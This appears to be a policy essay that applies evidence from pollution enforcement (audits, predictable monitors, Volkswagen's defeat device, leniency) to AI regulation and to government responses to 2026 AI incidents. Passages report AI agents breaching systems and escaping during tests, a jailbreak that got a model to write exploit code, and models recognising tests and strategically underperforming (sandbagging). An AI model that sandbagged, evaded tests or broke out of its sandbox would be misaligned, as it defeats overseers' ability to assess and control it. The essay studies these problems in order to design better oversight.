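RCA could mislead its regulator with words alone, but a company whose product has to pass a test must either make the product safe or make it look safe. The case for a firm response depends on which it chooses. In the running example, if hiding a danger costs the owner 9, restricting every system that raises an alarm leads the owner to take precautions. If hiding it costs 6, the owner conceals the danger instead, and the rule does more harm than ignoring every alarm. The advice changes at a cost of 8.

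Real owners presumably differ. Suppose hiding a danger is easy for some, who lose 6 by doing it, and hard for others, who lose 9. A government that acts on five alarms in six would lose 1.67 per system if hiding were hard for every owner and 5.25 if it were easy for every owner. If it acted on only 60% of alarms, it would lose 3.68 either way. The stronger response is therefore better unless more than about 56% of owners find hiding easy. If exactly half do, the government would lose 3.46 under the best single rule. If it could tell the two groups apart, it could apply a different rule to each and lose 2.67.

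Nobody has measured these shares for AI developers. Economists have measured how firms react to inspectors, auditors and monitors in other industries, most often in pollution control, where researchers can take separate readings.

### Inspectors who choose where to go

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. It covered 960 heavily polluting plants in three districts between 2009 and 2011, according to a project summary of the same name from J-PAL, a research network that runs field experiments. The researchers picked 481 plants at random for extra inspections, so inspectors could not choose which plants got them. Each of these plants was certain to get one inspection early in the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. The other 479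 plants stayed under the old system, in which inspectors largely chose which plants to visit.

Inspections more than doubled, but compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors chose for themselves. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues used these data to model the regulator's choices and estimated that an inspection the regulator assigns cuts pollution three times as much as a random one.

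Supporters of discretion can fairly cite this result, with some care. The factor of three comes from simulations, so it depends on the model's assumptions as well as on the experiment. The experiment also concerned discretion over which plants to inspect, and did not test whether officials should fix their response to what they find. A government could let inspectors choose their targets and still commit in advance to a penalty. The study also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting, so better monitoring would cut emissions further.

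The weak effect of the extra visits also points to a third response besides precaution and concealment, which is to carry on as before. The regulator in this state reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so a plant slightly over it could expect more visits but few serious consequences.

### Auditors paid by the plants they audit

The same regulator also relied on private auditors. Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, takes readings and sends a report to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in two regions. Half of them, chosen at random, came under new rules:

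- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat ones.

Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, perhaps because a plant that looked very clean would have attracted more attention. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. For most plants, a proper audit would have cost more than that, so some auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported.

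The reform cut false reports of compliance by 80%, to about 6%. Auditors who worked for plants in both groups reported more honestly on those under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Six months after the last audit, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than in the comparison group. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average.) The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

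The Gujarat audit reform is the closest real counterpart to raising the cost of concealment from 6 to 9. Hiding became harder, and the firms with the most to fear took precautions, though many people would have expected more bribery there instead. On paper, the old system already limited auditors to three years in a row at the same plant and let them lose their certificates for false reports. Rotation is one of the remedies Wills suggests for captured supervisors, but it did little in Gujarat while the plants still chose and paid the auditors.

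The experiment cannot show which part of the reform caused the result, because all four were introduced together. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the result may not apply to other industries or countries. And plants may need more than two years to find new ways around the rules, such as bribing the agency that repeats the readings.

### Air monitors that run one day in six

A firm that knows when it will be checked does not need to corrupt anyone to pass. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) studied US air monitors that measure fine particles only every sixth day, on a schedule the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes a year ahead. He used satellite images to compare the air on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013.

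Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a small gap about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was over 7% when the previous month's pollution had exceeded the annual standard, and close to zero when the air had recently been clean. Zou tested the explanation and found no gap at sites that measured every day, or at sites that followed the same schedule for pollutants without a legal limit. When a monitor that ran every sixth day closed, the gap disappeared because pollution rose on the days that had once been monitored.

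Local governments seem to have been involved. The EPA judges whole counties, and a county that fails may lose highway money and face stricter rules for its factories. Cities can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy when the air is bad. In 346 areas, they were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. The difference accounts for only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, but officials made these decisions in public. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 US monitors for suspicious shutdowns and found clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. A national government that leaves AI testing to state or regional bodies might therefore have to watch those bodies too, especially where a developer is a large local employer.

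Measuring more often looks like a fairly cheap remedy. At sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou still found signs of gaming at these sites when no daily monitor was nearby. The EPA estimated in 1993 that daily measurement cost about $41,000 per site each year, compared with $21,000 for measurement every sixth day.

Satellites measure a column of air ten kilometres wide once each morning, so the study cannot identify which factories cut back. It does show that the cutbacks were temporary. A regulator relying only on its own monitors would have believed the air was cleaner than it was.

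Volkswagen did something similar with software. Its diesel cars carried a *defeat device*, which detected the conditions of an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only then. On ordinary roads, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. Researchers found the gap by measuring exhaust on the road, and US regulators publicly accused the company in September 2015.

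The Volkswagen case illustrates why concealment can take little effort when a product runs on software, though the case is extreme and doesn't show how many carmakers cheat. Volkswagen's engineers could write the code once and install it in every car, whereas cleaner exhaust would have required extra equipment, more fuel or reduced performance in each one. A developer that trained a model to fail a known test would likewise do the work once and copy the result. The emissions test was also public and repeatable, as supporters of clear rules usually ask. Road testing defeated the device because the software could not recognise it as a test.

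### Confession and self-reporting

Some regulators try to encourage candour by rewarding it. In the United States, prosecutors promise leniency to members of a *cartel*, a group of companies that secretly fix prices, if they confess early. Only the first company to come forward gets full immunity, so each member has to worry that another will confess first.

Researchers can't count the cartels that nobody catches, so leniency's effect on cartels is hard to measure. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, looked for indirect evidence in all US cartel charges over 20 years. If leniency helps to catch cartels, discoveries should jump when it begins. If it also deters them, discoveries should later fall below their old level, because fewer cartels form. US discoveries followed roughly this path around a 1993 reform that made leniency more generous, and Miller concludes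 that the data are consistent with better detection and deterrence. But the study had no comparison group, so other changes in those years, such as in the size of fines, could have contributed. The European Commission's first leniency programme, from 1996, did not clearly make collusion harder.

The OECD's *The future of leniency programmes* (2023) reports that leniency applications in OECD countries fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021. Cartels may have become rarer, or companies may no longer have thought confession worthwhile. A fall in incident reports from AI developers would be just as hard to interpret.

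A single company reporting its own violation is not racing others to report first. Under the EPA's audit policy, such a company can have some penalties reduced or waived if it promises to police itself from then on. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that reported their own violations later complied better and polluted less, and that regulators inspected them less. An earlier version of the paper found strong evidence of improvement among facilities with clean records but none among those with poor ones. Short said in *Virtue or Else* (Stanford Social Innovation Review) that watching self-reporting companies works better than warning them.

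Companies chose whether to report, so those that did may already have been planning to improve. A regulator deciding where to send inspectors can still treat a report as a useful sign, whether or not reporting caused the improvement. But the distinction matters a good deal to a regulator that hopes leniency will make careless companies careful.

Facilities with good and bad records correspond to the mixed population in the running example. If a regulator gives the same relief to every company that reports, some of it will go to companies that have not changed. A regulator with long records can identify many of these companies, but one that supervises a new industry has little evidence for doing so.

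### Firms that learn where the line is

The pollution studies show firms and officials working around a measurement. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) asks whether firms would also cluster closer to a legal limit if governments wrote rules precisely enough for a computer to apply. This matters for if-then commitments, which work better the more exactly they define their trigger.

The study is a computer simulation. In each run, 80 firms choose repeatedly among seven strategies, from exceeding the standard to openly breaking it. They learn by trial and error which is most profitable, and they sometimes copy successful rivals. If θ_t is the limit at time *t*, *r*_it is the risk firm *i* actually takes and *N* is the number of firms, the share of firms just inside the limit is

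B_t = (1/*N*) × (number of firms with 0 ≤ θ_t − *r*_it ≤ ε)

where ε is a small margin, set at 0.045 against a starting limit of 0.58. He keeps this separate from the share that appear to be near the limit in the regulator's data. Otherwise a more accurate measurement could look like a change in behaviour.

| Rules in the simulation | Firms just inside the limit | Harm to consumers (model's own scale) |
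|---|---|---|
| Vague and fixed | 36.7% | 0.175 |
| Precise and fixed | 41.1% | 0.202 |
| Precise, revised when problems appear | 40.9% | 0.194 |
| Precise and revised, with random audits and checks on actual harm | 38.0% | 0.177 |

Precise rules led more firms to operate right at the limit of what was allowed, and harm increased. Updating the rules reduced harm somewhat but did not reliably move firms away from the limit, because they learned where the new one was. Random audits and checks on harm helped more, without adding to the expected number of audits. Most of that gain came from the checks on harm. In He's results, removing the checks raised harm to 0.197, while removing the random element raised it only to 0.179. Even the best precise regime led to slightly more harm than vague rules.

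He cautions that the costs, profits and harms are invented and that the study estimates nothing about any real industry. A simulation like this can show that its assumptions are enough to produce a pattern, but not that real firms meet those assumptions or how often the pattern occurs. The reported significance tests describe variation between random runs of one model, and more runs would make almost any difference look significant.

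Some of the result also follows closely from the assumptions. In the simulation, precise rules sharpen measurement and also make firms adjust faster and copy their rivals more. When He changed only the sharpness of measurement, the share of firms near the line was 37.6%, hardly different from the figure for vague rules. Removing only the extra copying left the share at 40.5%, and removing only the faster adjustment left it at 40.0%, compared with 41.3% in the same set of runs with all three effects. The result therefore doesn't depend on either behavioral assumption alone, but most of it depends on precise rules changing how firms behave as well as what the regulator can measure. The running example also relies on an assumption about how much firms pay to hide, which only evidence can test.

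### How the 2026 breaches came to light

The evidence on AI developers is much thinner. Several incidents became public in 2026, by different routes.

| Incident | How it became known |
|---|---|
| Breach by OpenAI's agent of Australia's Medicare portal, June | OpenAI found it in its logs in August and told the agency on 10 September |
| Attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, July | The victim noticed and reported it to law enforcement |
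| Breaches during tests of Anthropic's models | Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July |
| Google breach in May | Google confirmed it in September, after a press report |
| OpenAI's "wiki incident" | OpenAI discussed it publicly in September, after Reuters had reported it |

The cases can't show whether Anthropic or Google is more open. If two equally open companies each had a 50% chance of disclosing a breach before the press found it, only one of them would do so in half of all such pairs. The observed difference would therefore be common even between equally open companies.

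The timing also differs. Anthropic went public in the same month that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, when other developers had an obvious reason to search their own records and to expect outsiders to be looking. Anthropic may have been motivated by candour, fear of discovery or both. Google's two dates do not show when it learned of the breach, and withholding the news from May would be very different from finding out in September. The victims, the damage and the legal advice may have differed too. Five incidents are too few to test all the plausible explanations.

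OpenAI's record is another reason not to attribute disclosure to a company's character. Its three incidents came out in different ways, through a victim, its own email and the press, so something other than the company's identity must account for at least part of the difference.

The most serious gap in the evidence is the incidents that never became public. A list of public breaches includes every one that companies disclosed but only some of those they concealed, so it makes companies look more open than they are. The Gujarat researchers avoided this problem by taking their own readings at plants whose auditors had reported no problem. An equivalent for AI would be to search the logs of randomly chosen test runs, including those a developer had reported as uneventful, and count the incidents the developer missed or left out. Until someone does that, more company announcements would add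 little evidence.

### Weak tests, late reports and models that hold back

Developers' documented failings so far are mostly delays and omissions. OpenAI waited four weeks before telling the Australian government about the Medicare breach, and it had left some training runs unmonitored. Microsoft never published a report on Bing Chat.

None of these cases shows a developer paying to make a dangerous system pass a test. They fit better with a company that investigated too little, or waited for a fuller account before reporting. Competitive pressure can cause both without anyone intending to deceive. Still, the absence of proven tampering is weak reassurance. Before the Gujarat experiment, everyone involved agreed that the audits were unreliable, but nobody knew that 29% of readings falsely showed compliance.

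A poor test result can also have a cause unrelated to the developer's intentions. Some models can already recognise a test, and a model that does so may behave better than usual or show less than its full ability. Researchers call this underperformance *sandbagging* when it is strategic. Evidence that a model can recognise a test is not evidence that it underperforms on one, and neither finding would prove that the developer trained it to underperform.

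The distinction changes the policy advice. Suppose that a dangerous system in the running example evades the test by itself, so that it raises an alarm only 30% of the time, and that its owner loses nothing from the evasion. If the government acts on every alarm, the owner expects to lose 6 by doing nothing and 14 by taking precautions, so it does nothing. Only one alarm in seven is then genuine, and the government does best to ignore them all and accept a loss of 5.0. The government cannot reduce this loss by promising a different response rate. A fine for concealment does not help either, because the owner has not concealed anything.

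In that case, the only remedy is much better tests. The government would need to catch more than 36% of dangerous systems before acting on alarms did more good than harm, and about 70% before a guaranteed response persuaded owners to take precautions. But the developer may know as little as the government about what a model can do, and may also want to find out. Officials and developers could then study the model together, which would be hard if the developer had rigged the test.

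Precaution and concealment look alike from outside, since both produce a reassuring test score. Training records and internal messages could distinguish them. If the model's abilities seem to vanish after a particular round of training, testing a version saved before that round could too. This is a practical reason to let inspectors examine how a developer built a system as well as the finished product.

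### What carries over to AI

The audit experiment probably transfers best to AI, because it concerns who chooses and pays the person doing the checking. Outside testers of AI models depend on developers for access, even when developers don't pay them, and a tester who embarrasses a company may not receive its next model. A public body could assign testers at random, pay them from a levy on all developers and repeat a fraction of their tests without notice. Checking their work would be harder than it was in Gujarat, where two instruments measuring the same chimney should roughly agree. Two competent teams can disagree about a model's abilities because they used different tools or scored cheating differently, so paying testers according to how well their results match might reward them for being cautious and copying standard methods.

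Zou's finding about predictable monitoring should also apply to AI, and the effect may be stronger there, because a county has to persuade drivers and factories to cut back for a day, whereas a model can change its behaviour within one conversation. This is a reason to use unannounced tests and to monitor systems in ordinary use. A simulation by He suggests adding checks on actual harm, and he recommends choosing at random who gets a closer look while keeping the rules public. However, checks on harm come too late for a danger that might appear only once.

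There is no reason to expect effects of the same size in AI, such as a 1.6% gap between tested and untested behaviour or an audit reform that removes 80% of false reports. Pollution limits are also numbers that any competent chemist can check, whereas much of the argument about AI is over what to measure.

Inspectors' skill at choosing which companies to inspect may matter less for AI than it did in Gujarat, where the regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants. A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and a government could afford to inspect them all. Inspectors would still have to choose where to look inside each company, which would have far more records than anyone can read. Gujarat's inspectors chose well partly because they had seen many plants before. The first AI inspectors will lack that experience, so it would be sensible to supplement their judgement with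 a random sample of logs, which would also help them learn over time how good their judgement is.

Leniency for cartels is the least applicable precedent. It works because each member fears that another will report first, but a developer that hides a dangerous test result shares the secret with no rival. Its employees do know, so a reward for the first person to report a concealed result would recreate some of that race, and would make hiding riskier for the developer with each additional engineer who had to know.

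## Whether governments follow through

A developer decides how seriously to take a threat, or a promise of leniency, by asking what officials will do when the time comes.

### How fear of a rival changes the decision

In the running example, the government restricts a system when the chance of danger is above one in six, because a missed danger costs society 50 and a mistaken restriction costs 10. An official who worries about foreign competitors may feel the second cost more strongly. Suppose a mistaken restriction feels as if it costs 30. The official then acts only if

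50*p* > 30(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 37.5%

An alarm raises the estimated probability that the system is dangerous to only 31%, so the official lets it through whenever the perceived burden of stopping it exceeds about 22.

Some American officials appear to be well above that level. Axios reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of China, "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters."

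Developers can work out the consequences. The table shows the version of the example in which hiding a danger is hard and the government keeps its discretion. The actual loss from a mistaken restriction is 10 in every row, and only the official's view of that loss changes.

| Felt cost of a mistaken restriction | Chance of danger needed to act | Systems left dangerous | Society's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
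| 5 | 9.1% | 2.4% | 2.03 |
| 10 | 16.7% | 4.8% | 2.38 |
| 20 | 28.6% | 9.1% | 3.03 |
| 30 | 37.5% | 10% | 5.0 |

In the last row, no alarm is ever convincing enough, so owners take no precautions and the test might as well not exist.

The fear may be justified. If society really does lose 30 from a mistaken restriction, even the best fixed rule, which acts on five alarms in six, results in a loss of 5.0 per system, the same as allowing everything. If owners' spending on precautions counts too, the rule stops being worthwhile once the loss from a mistaken restriction reaches 24. So if Bessent is right about the stakes, the government should not make the threat. If he exaggerates them, someone who feels less pressure from China should make the decision.

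Owners who only partly believe that the government will act may also take no precautions. They take precautions only if they think the chance of a restriction after an alarm is at least five in six (about 83%). Suppose they think it is 70%, so they take none, and the government then acts on every alarm. Society loses 2.8 per system, instead of the 2.0 it would lose if owners took precautions, and the government has to restrict 26% of all systems instead of 20%.

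### Tying hands and sinking costs

In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished between tying hands and sinking costs. A state that ties its hands suffers a loss only if it breaks its word, while one that sinks costs bears them whatever it does afterwards. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies his work to the question of how the United States could reassure its adversaries about powerful AI. Mobilising troops in a crisis, one of Fearon's examples, shows by its expense that the state cares about the outcome, and also leaves the state better prepared to fight.

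In the running example, after an alarm, an official with a felt cost of 30 expects to lose 20.8 by restricting the system and 15.4 by allowing it, so the official allows it. Even if the government has already spent a large sum on announcing its determination, these expected losses stay the same. But if allowing the system would also bring a penalty of more than 5.4, such as a lost court case or a public humiliation, the official restricts it.

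The penalty has to be largest when the threat works best. If every owner has taken precautions, all alarms are false. The same official then expects to lose 30 by acting and nothing by holding back, so only a penalty above 30 would make the official act.

Spending on an inspectorate is more like mobilisation than like a pure sunk cost. It shows some determination, and inspectors who can tell a genuine alarm from a false one also make it easier to act later.

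Governments can commit themselves to act in several ways. For example, a statute can let a court order an agency to act, so that an official who does nothing has to defend the decision in public. Companies know this and fight such laws before they pass. According to Axios, New York Assemblymember Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts, while the company's own leaders were warning that the AI race was going too fast.

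A government could instead give the decision to an independent agency with different priorities. In the table above, an agency that gave the harm from a mistaken restriction only half its real weight would reduce the loss from 2.38 to 2.03 without any binding rule. For this to work, the agency's staff would have to stay independent after a few unpopular decisions, when ministers might want to replace them.

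An automatic trigger would impose a restriction without anyone having to persuade an official to act. The restriction could then stay in force until an official signed a public order lifting it. Officials usually find it easiest to do nothing, and doing nothing would leave the restriction in place. The trigger would still need a test that someone trusted, and legislators could suspend it in a crisis.

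A reputation for following through is more useful to a government in this field than in most, because it deals repeatedly with the same few developers and they all watch how it treats the others. Backing down with one company makes the others doubt that it will follow through with them. Following through improves its reputation only if the other developers can see what it did and why.

### What firms infer when no inspector comes

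Even a government determined to act may lack the means. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) models a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector can do the job. A *constrained* inspector can rarely carry out an audit, however useful it would be. A *functioning* inspector can make an audit more likely by trying harder, but can't guarantee one. The firm sees whether it is audited. If an audit finds a violation, the relationship ends and the firm loses everything it might have earned later.

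Let *q* be the constrained inspector's audit rate, *x* the functioning inspector's higher rate, and μ the firm's estimate of the chance that its inspector is constrained. After a period without an audit, the estimate rises to

μ′ = μ(1 − *q*) / [μ(1 − *q*) + (1 − μ)(1 − *x*)]

Each further missed audit makes the firm more convinced that it faces the weak type of inspector. Eventually the firm expects so few audits that it breaks the rules, even though a functioning inspector would by then be trying as hard as possible. Lukyanov calls this a *capacity trap*, and it happens without either type of inspector becoming less able.

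An example with invented numbers shows how fast this can happen. Suppose the firm initially sees a 20% chance that its inspector is constrained. In the uneven system below, a constrained inspector audits 10% of the time and a functioning one 50%. In the steadier system, the rates are 30% and 45%, so both systems have the same average audit rate at the start.

| Audits missed in a row | Chance of an audit the firm expects, uneven system | Chance of an audit the firm expects, steadier system |
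|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 42% |
| 2 | 32% | 41% |
| 4 | 21% | 39% |

Suppose an audit catches a violation 80% of the time, and the firm gains 1 if it gets away with a violation and loses 4 if caught. Ignoring the future, the firm breaks the rules when it thinks the chance of an audit is below 25%. Its estimate falls that low after four missed audits in the uneven system, but never in the steadier one, where even the constrained inspector audits 30% of the time. Lukyanov proves more generally that a higher minimum audit rate keeps the firm's expectations higher after a run of missed audits.

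The result has limits. A firm that cares a lot about the future may need a very long silence before it changes its behaviour, and the paper does not show that such a silence will always occur. An audit that finds nothing can also interrupt the process, because it proves that the inspector can carry one out. And an AI developer caught breaking a rule would probably pay a fine and stay in business, which the model doesn't cover.

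A developer knows how often inspectors have visited. An agency with a tight budget should therefore be wary of concentrating its visits in one campaign followed by a quiet year, because the developer may conclude that the agency can't sustain inspections. Commitment devices wouldn't help in this case, since they address doubts about whether the agency is willing to act, not whether it is able to.

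### Making restraint believable

Patell and Guest consider the opposite problem of how a powerful state can convince others that it will hold back. They worry that a country might attack the United States if it expected American AI to threaten its survival. The United States would then want to make a credible promise not to use its advantage that way.

A government's promise of restraint can be hard to trust for two reasons. The first is the *power shift problem*: a promise that is easy to keep today has to hold after the state has become far stronger and has much more to gain by breaking it. The second is the *type shift problem*: the people in charge may change, or change their minds. An aggressive government could also imitate a restrained one until it had the power it wanted. Making the promise public helps only if the penalty for breaking it would outweigh what an aggressive government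 stood to gain, and voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary.

A government may not keep a promise of leniency to developers who report a danger. It gains power over them once it has the report, and the minister who made the promise may have left office by then.

Patell and Guest also discuss what they call *foreclosure guarantees*, steps that make the feared action difficult or impossible. A law that barred regulators from using a company's own incident report as evidence against it would be a modest equivalent. Regulators could still act on the danger, but they would need other grounds for a fine.

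Patell and Guest are more optimistic about cases where adversaries are unsure whether the threat is real, because a state then needs to provide less reassurance. The running example gives less reason for optimism. When hiding a danger is easy, the loss falls to 3.68 if developers believe the government's promise to act on only 60% of alarms. If they expect officials to act on every alarm, all owners of dangerous systems conceal the danger, and a government that still keeps its promise loses 5.18.

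Choosing the right official can help here too. Under discretion, when the official feels the real cost of 10, 88% of these owners conceal and the loss is 5.0. An official who feels a cost of 20 is more reluctant to act on alarms, so developers have less reason to make the alarms uninformative. The share who conceal falls to 16% and the loss to 3.92. A government should therefore choose an official tougher than itself if it wants to threaten developers, and a milder one if it wants to encourage candour. To decide which, it first needs to know how easily developers can hide a danger.

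### How governments acted in 2026

Governments had several chances to show developers what to expect in 2026.

| Case | Warning signal | Had the government fixed its response? | How fast it responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| US restriction on Claude Fable 5 | Another company's report of a way around its safeguards | No | Three days after release |
| US limit on GPT-5.6 | Abilities that officials saw in a preview | No, apart from a voluntary review process | Before release |
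| EU questions about escaped AI agents | Attacks that the agents carried out during tests | It had fixed its powers and maximum fines, but not when to use them | About three months after the July attack on Hugging Face |
| EU ban on AI-generated intimate images | None needed for any particular system | Yes, including the start date and maximum fines | Questions to companies on the first day |

On 21 May, the White House called off the signing of an executive order on AI security because of worries about competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) reports that President Trump said he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead". On 2 June, he signed a revised order that invited developers to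 submit their most advanced models for review before release and cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30.

In the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the order also expressly disclaims any authority to require a licence or advance approval for AI models. A developer reading the order in early June could reasonably have concluded that the government would not stop a release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted two models already on sale.

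### Who suspended Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

At 5.21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received what its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls an export control directive. It required the company to cut off access to two models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it complied by switching both models off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

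The government did not publish the directive or the reasons for it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that the most likely basis was a 2018 law on exports of goods and technology with military uses. This law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used such letters for sales of computer chips to China, but never this broadly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* reports that a US official confirmed the department had issued the directive.

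*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government first attributed the signal only to a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic argues that this was effectively a false alarm. In its tests, several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. It also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, found the safeguards extraordinarily strong. Without the government's account, outsiders can't tell whether officials misread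 the report or had other information.

Acting on a doubtful alarm may have been reasonable. In the running example, the government should restrict a system after an alarm even though two in three alarms are false. But an official with a felt cost of 30 who accepted the example's other numbers would not have acted on the Amazon report. To justify acting, that official would have to put the damage from a dangerous system above 67.5, rather than the example's 50. So Washington either worried less about losing time to China than its speeches suggested or thought Fable 5 was much more dangerous than the example assumes.

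The restriction ended in stages. On 26 June, the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day, about 18 days after switching it off. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new *classifier*, an automated filter that checks requests and answers. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. His wording suits a licensing system, although the government had stated in its order of 2 June that it was not creating one.

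The new filter probably gave officials a reason to lift the controls, but they were also under pressure to do so. Critics complained that the shutdown had given Chinese developers valuable time, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). The public record doesn't show how much each mattered, though knowing this would help developers decide how much to spend on safeguards.

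### What developers could learn from it

In *Locked Down*, an essay on the US government's growing control over AI, Leicht argues that the administration overreacted because it felt left out. As a result, he thinks, no sensible company will now release a leading model without first consulting the administration. He expects officials to repeatedly overreach, partly retreat under criticism, and keep some of the control they have gained.

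Anthropic's account complicates this explanation. The company says it tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others in the weeks before release. If so, cooperation did not protect the company, and developers may have learned that they need explicit permission rather than that being open is valuable.

Rivals learned less about whether precautions help. In the running example, an owner pays for precautions only if they lower the chance of a restriction by at least 50 percentage points. Anthropic says it doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before launch, but it still lost its product for 18 days. A rival might conclude that extra safeguards don't help much, or that they are what got the product back. Just Security suggested that the Commerce Department could settle this by publishing what threat it saw, what a company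 had to do about it, and whether other models had the same weakness.

Anthropic's own proposal would supply part of a fixed rule. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began to draft a scale for judging jailbreaks by four measures:

- how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort and skill it takes to use
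- how easily other people could find it

Anthropic would use the scale to decide how quickly to respond. A government could also tie its own responses to the scale, so developers would know in advance which discoveries might lead to them losing a product. The Amazon researchers' technique should score low on the scale's first measure, because other models could do what the researchers got Fable 5 to do. Officials would have reason to check the scale carefully, because the companies drafting it would benefit from low scores.

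### The limit on GPT-5.6

The US government intervened with OpenAI two weeks after it did with Anthropic. Two White House offices, one for cyber security and one for science and technology, asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. Axios' source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. The White House knew about these abilities because OpenAI had shown it the model beforehand.

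This was a request, and both the government and OpenAI treated it as one. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (26 June 2026) that it was starting the release with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. It objected to making this kind of process the long-term default, but called it the strongest path to a wider release within weeks.

That expectation proved correct. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports that CAISI ran more tests, OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, and the administration permitted a public release on 9 July. The limited preview lasted 13 days, less than half the review period in the executive order.

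OpenAI lost less than Anthropic did because it never had to withdraw a product from paying customers and could plan for the delay. This difference gives companies a reason to show officials a model early and accept a limit. But OpenAI made its decision after seeing what had happened to Fable 5, so the government's request carried an unspoken threat. The restriction on Anthropic may have done more for the government's reputation than anything in the order of 2 June.

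Developers can learn from that reputation that the government is willing to intervene, but not much about when it will. Officials were deciding on releases case by case, without a fixed approval framework, according to Mint's *OpenAI set for broad GPT-5.6 rollout after US govt nod*. Leicht reports that the administration later refused to publish its framework for access to the most advanced models, and that it plans to classify its decisions about which models count. Companies that deal with the White House regularly may learn how the framework works anyway, but a newcomer would have to guess. Outsiders could not tell whether the government had followed its own rules.

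The politics may also be less settled than the speeches imply. Leicht says that small banks' fears of cyberattacks drew Bessent, who warned against pausing, into the push for tighter controls. In the running example, such an official sees a mistaken restriction as very harmful but also expects great damage from a missed danger. Small changes in either view could reverse the official's decision, so a developer would find it hard to predict.

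Leicht wants Congress to pass a basic law soon, even an imperfect one, to discourage officials from overreaching. He also favours outside evaluators with real authority, partly so that intelligence agencies cannot claim to be the only ones who understand the models. Anthropic similarly said, on the day it lost Fable 5, that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

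### Europe's slower route

The European Union already has a statute. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In terms of Lukyanov's model, the office ended its silence after three weeks, although sending a letter is much easier than carrying out an audit.

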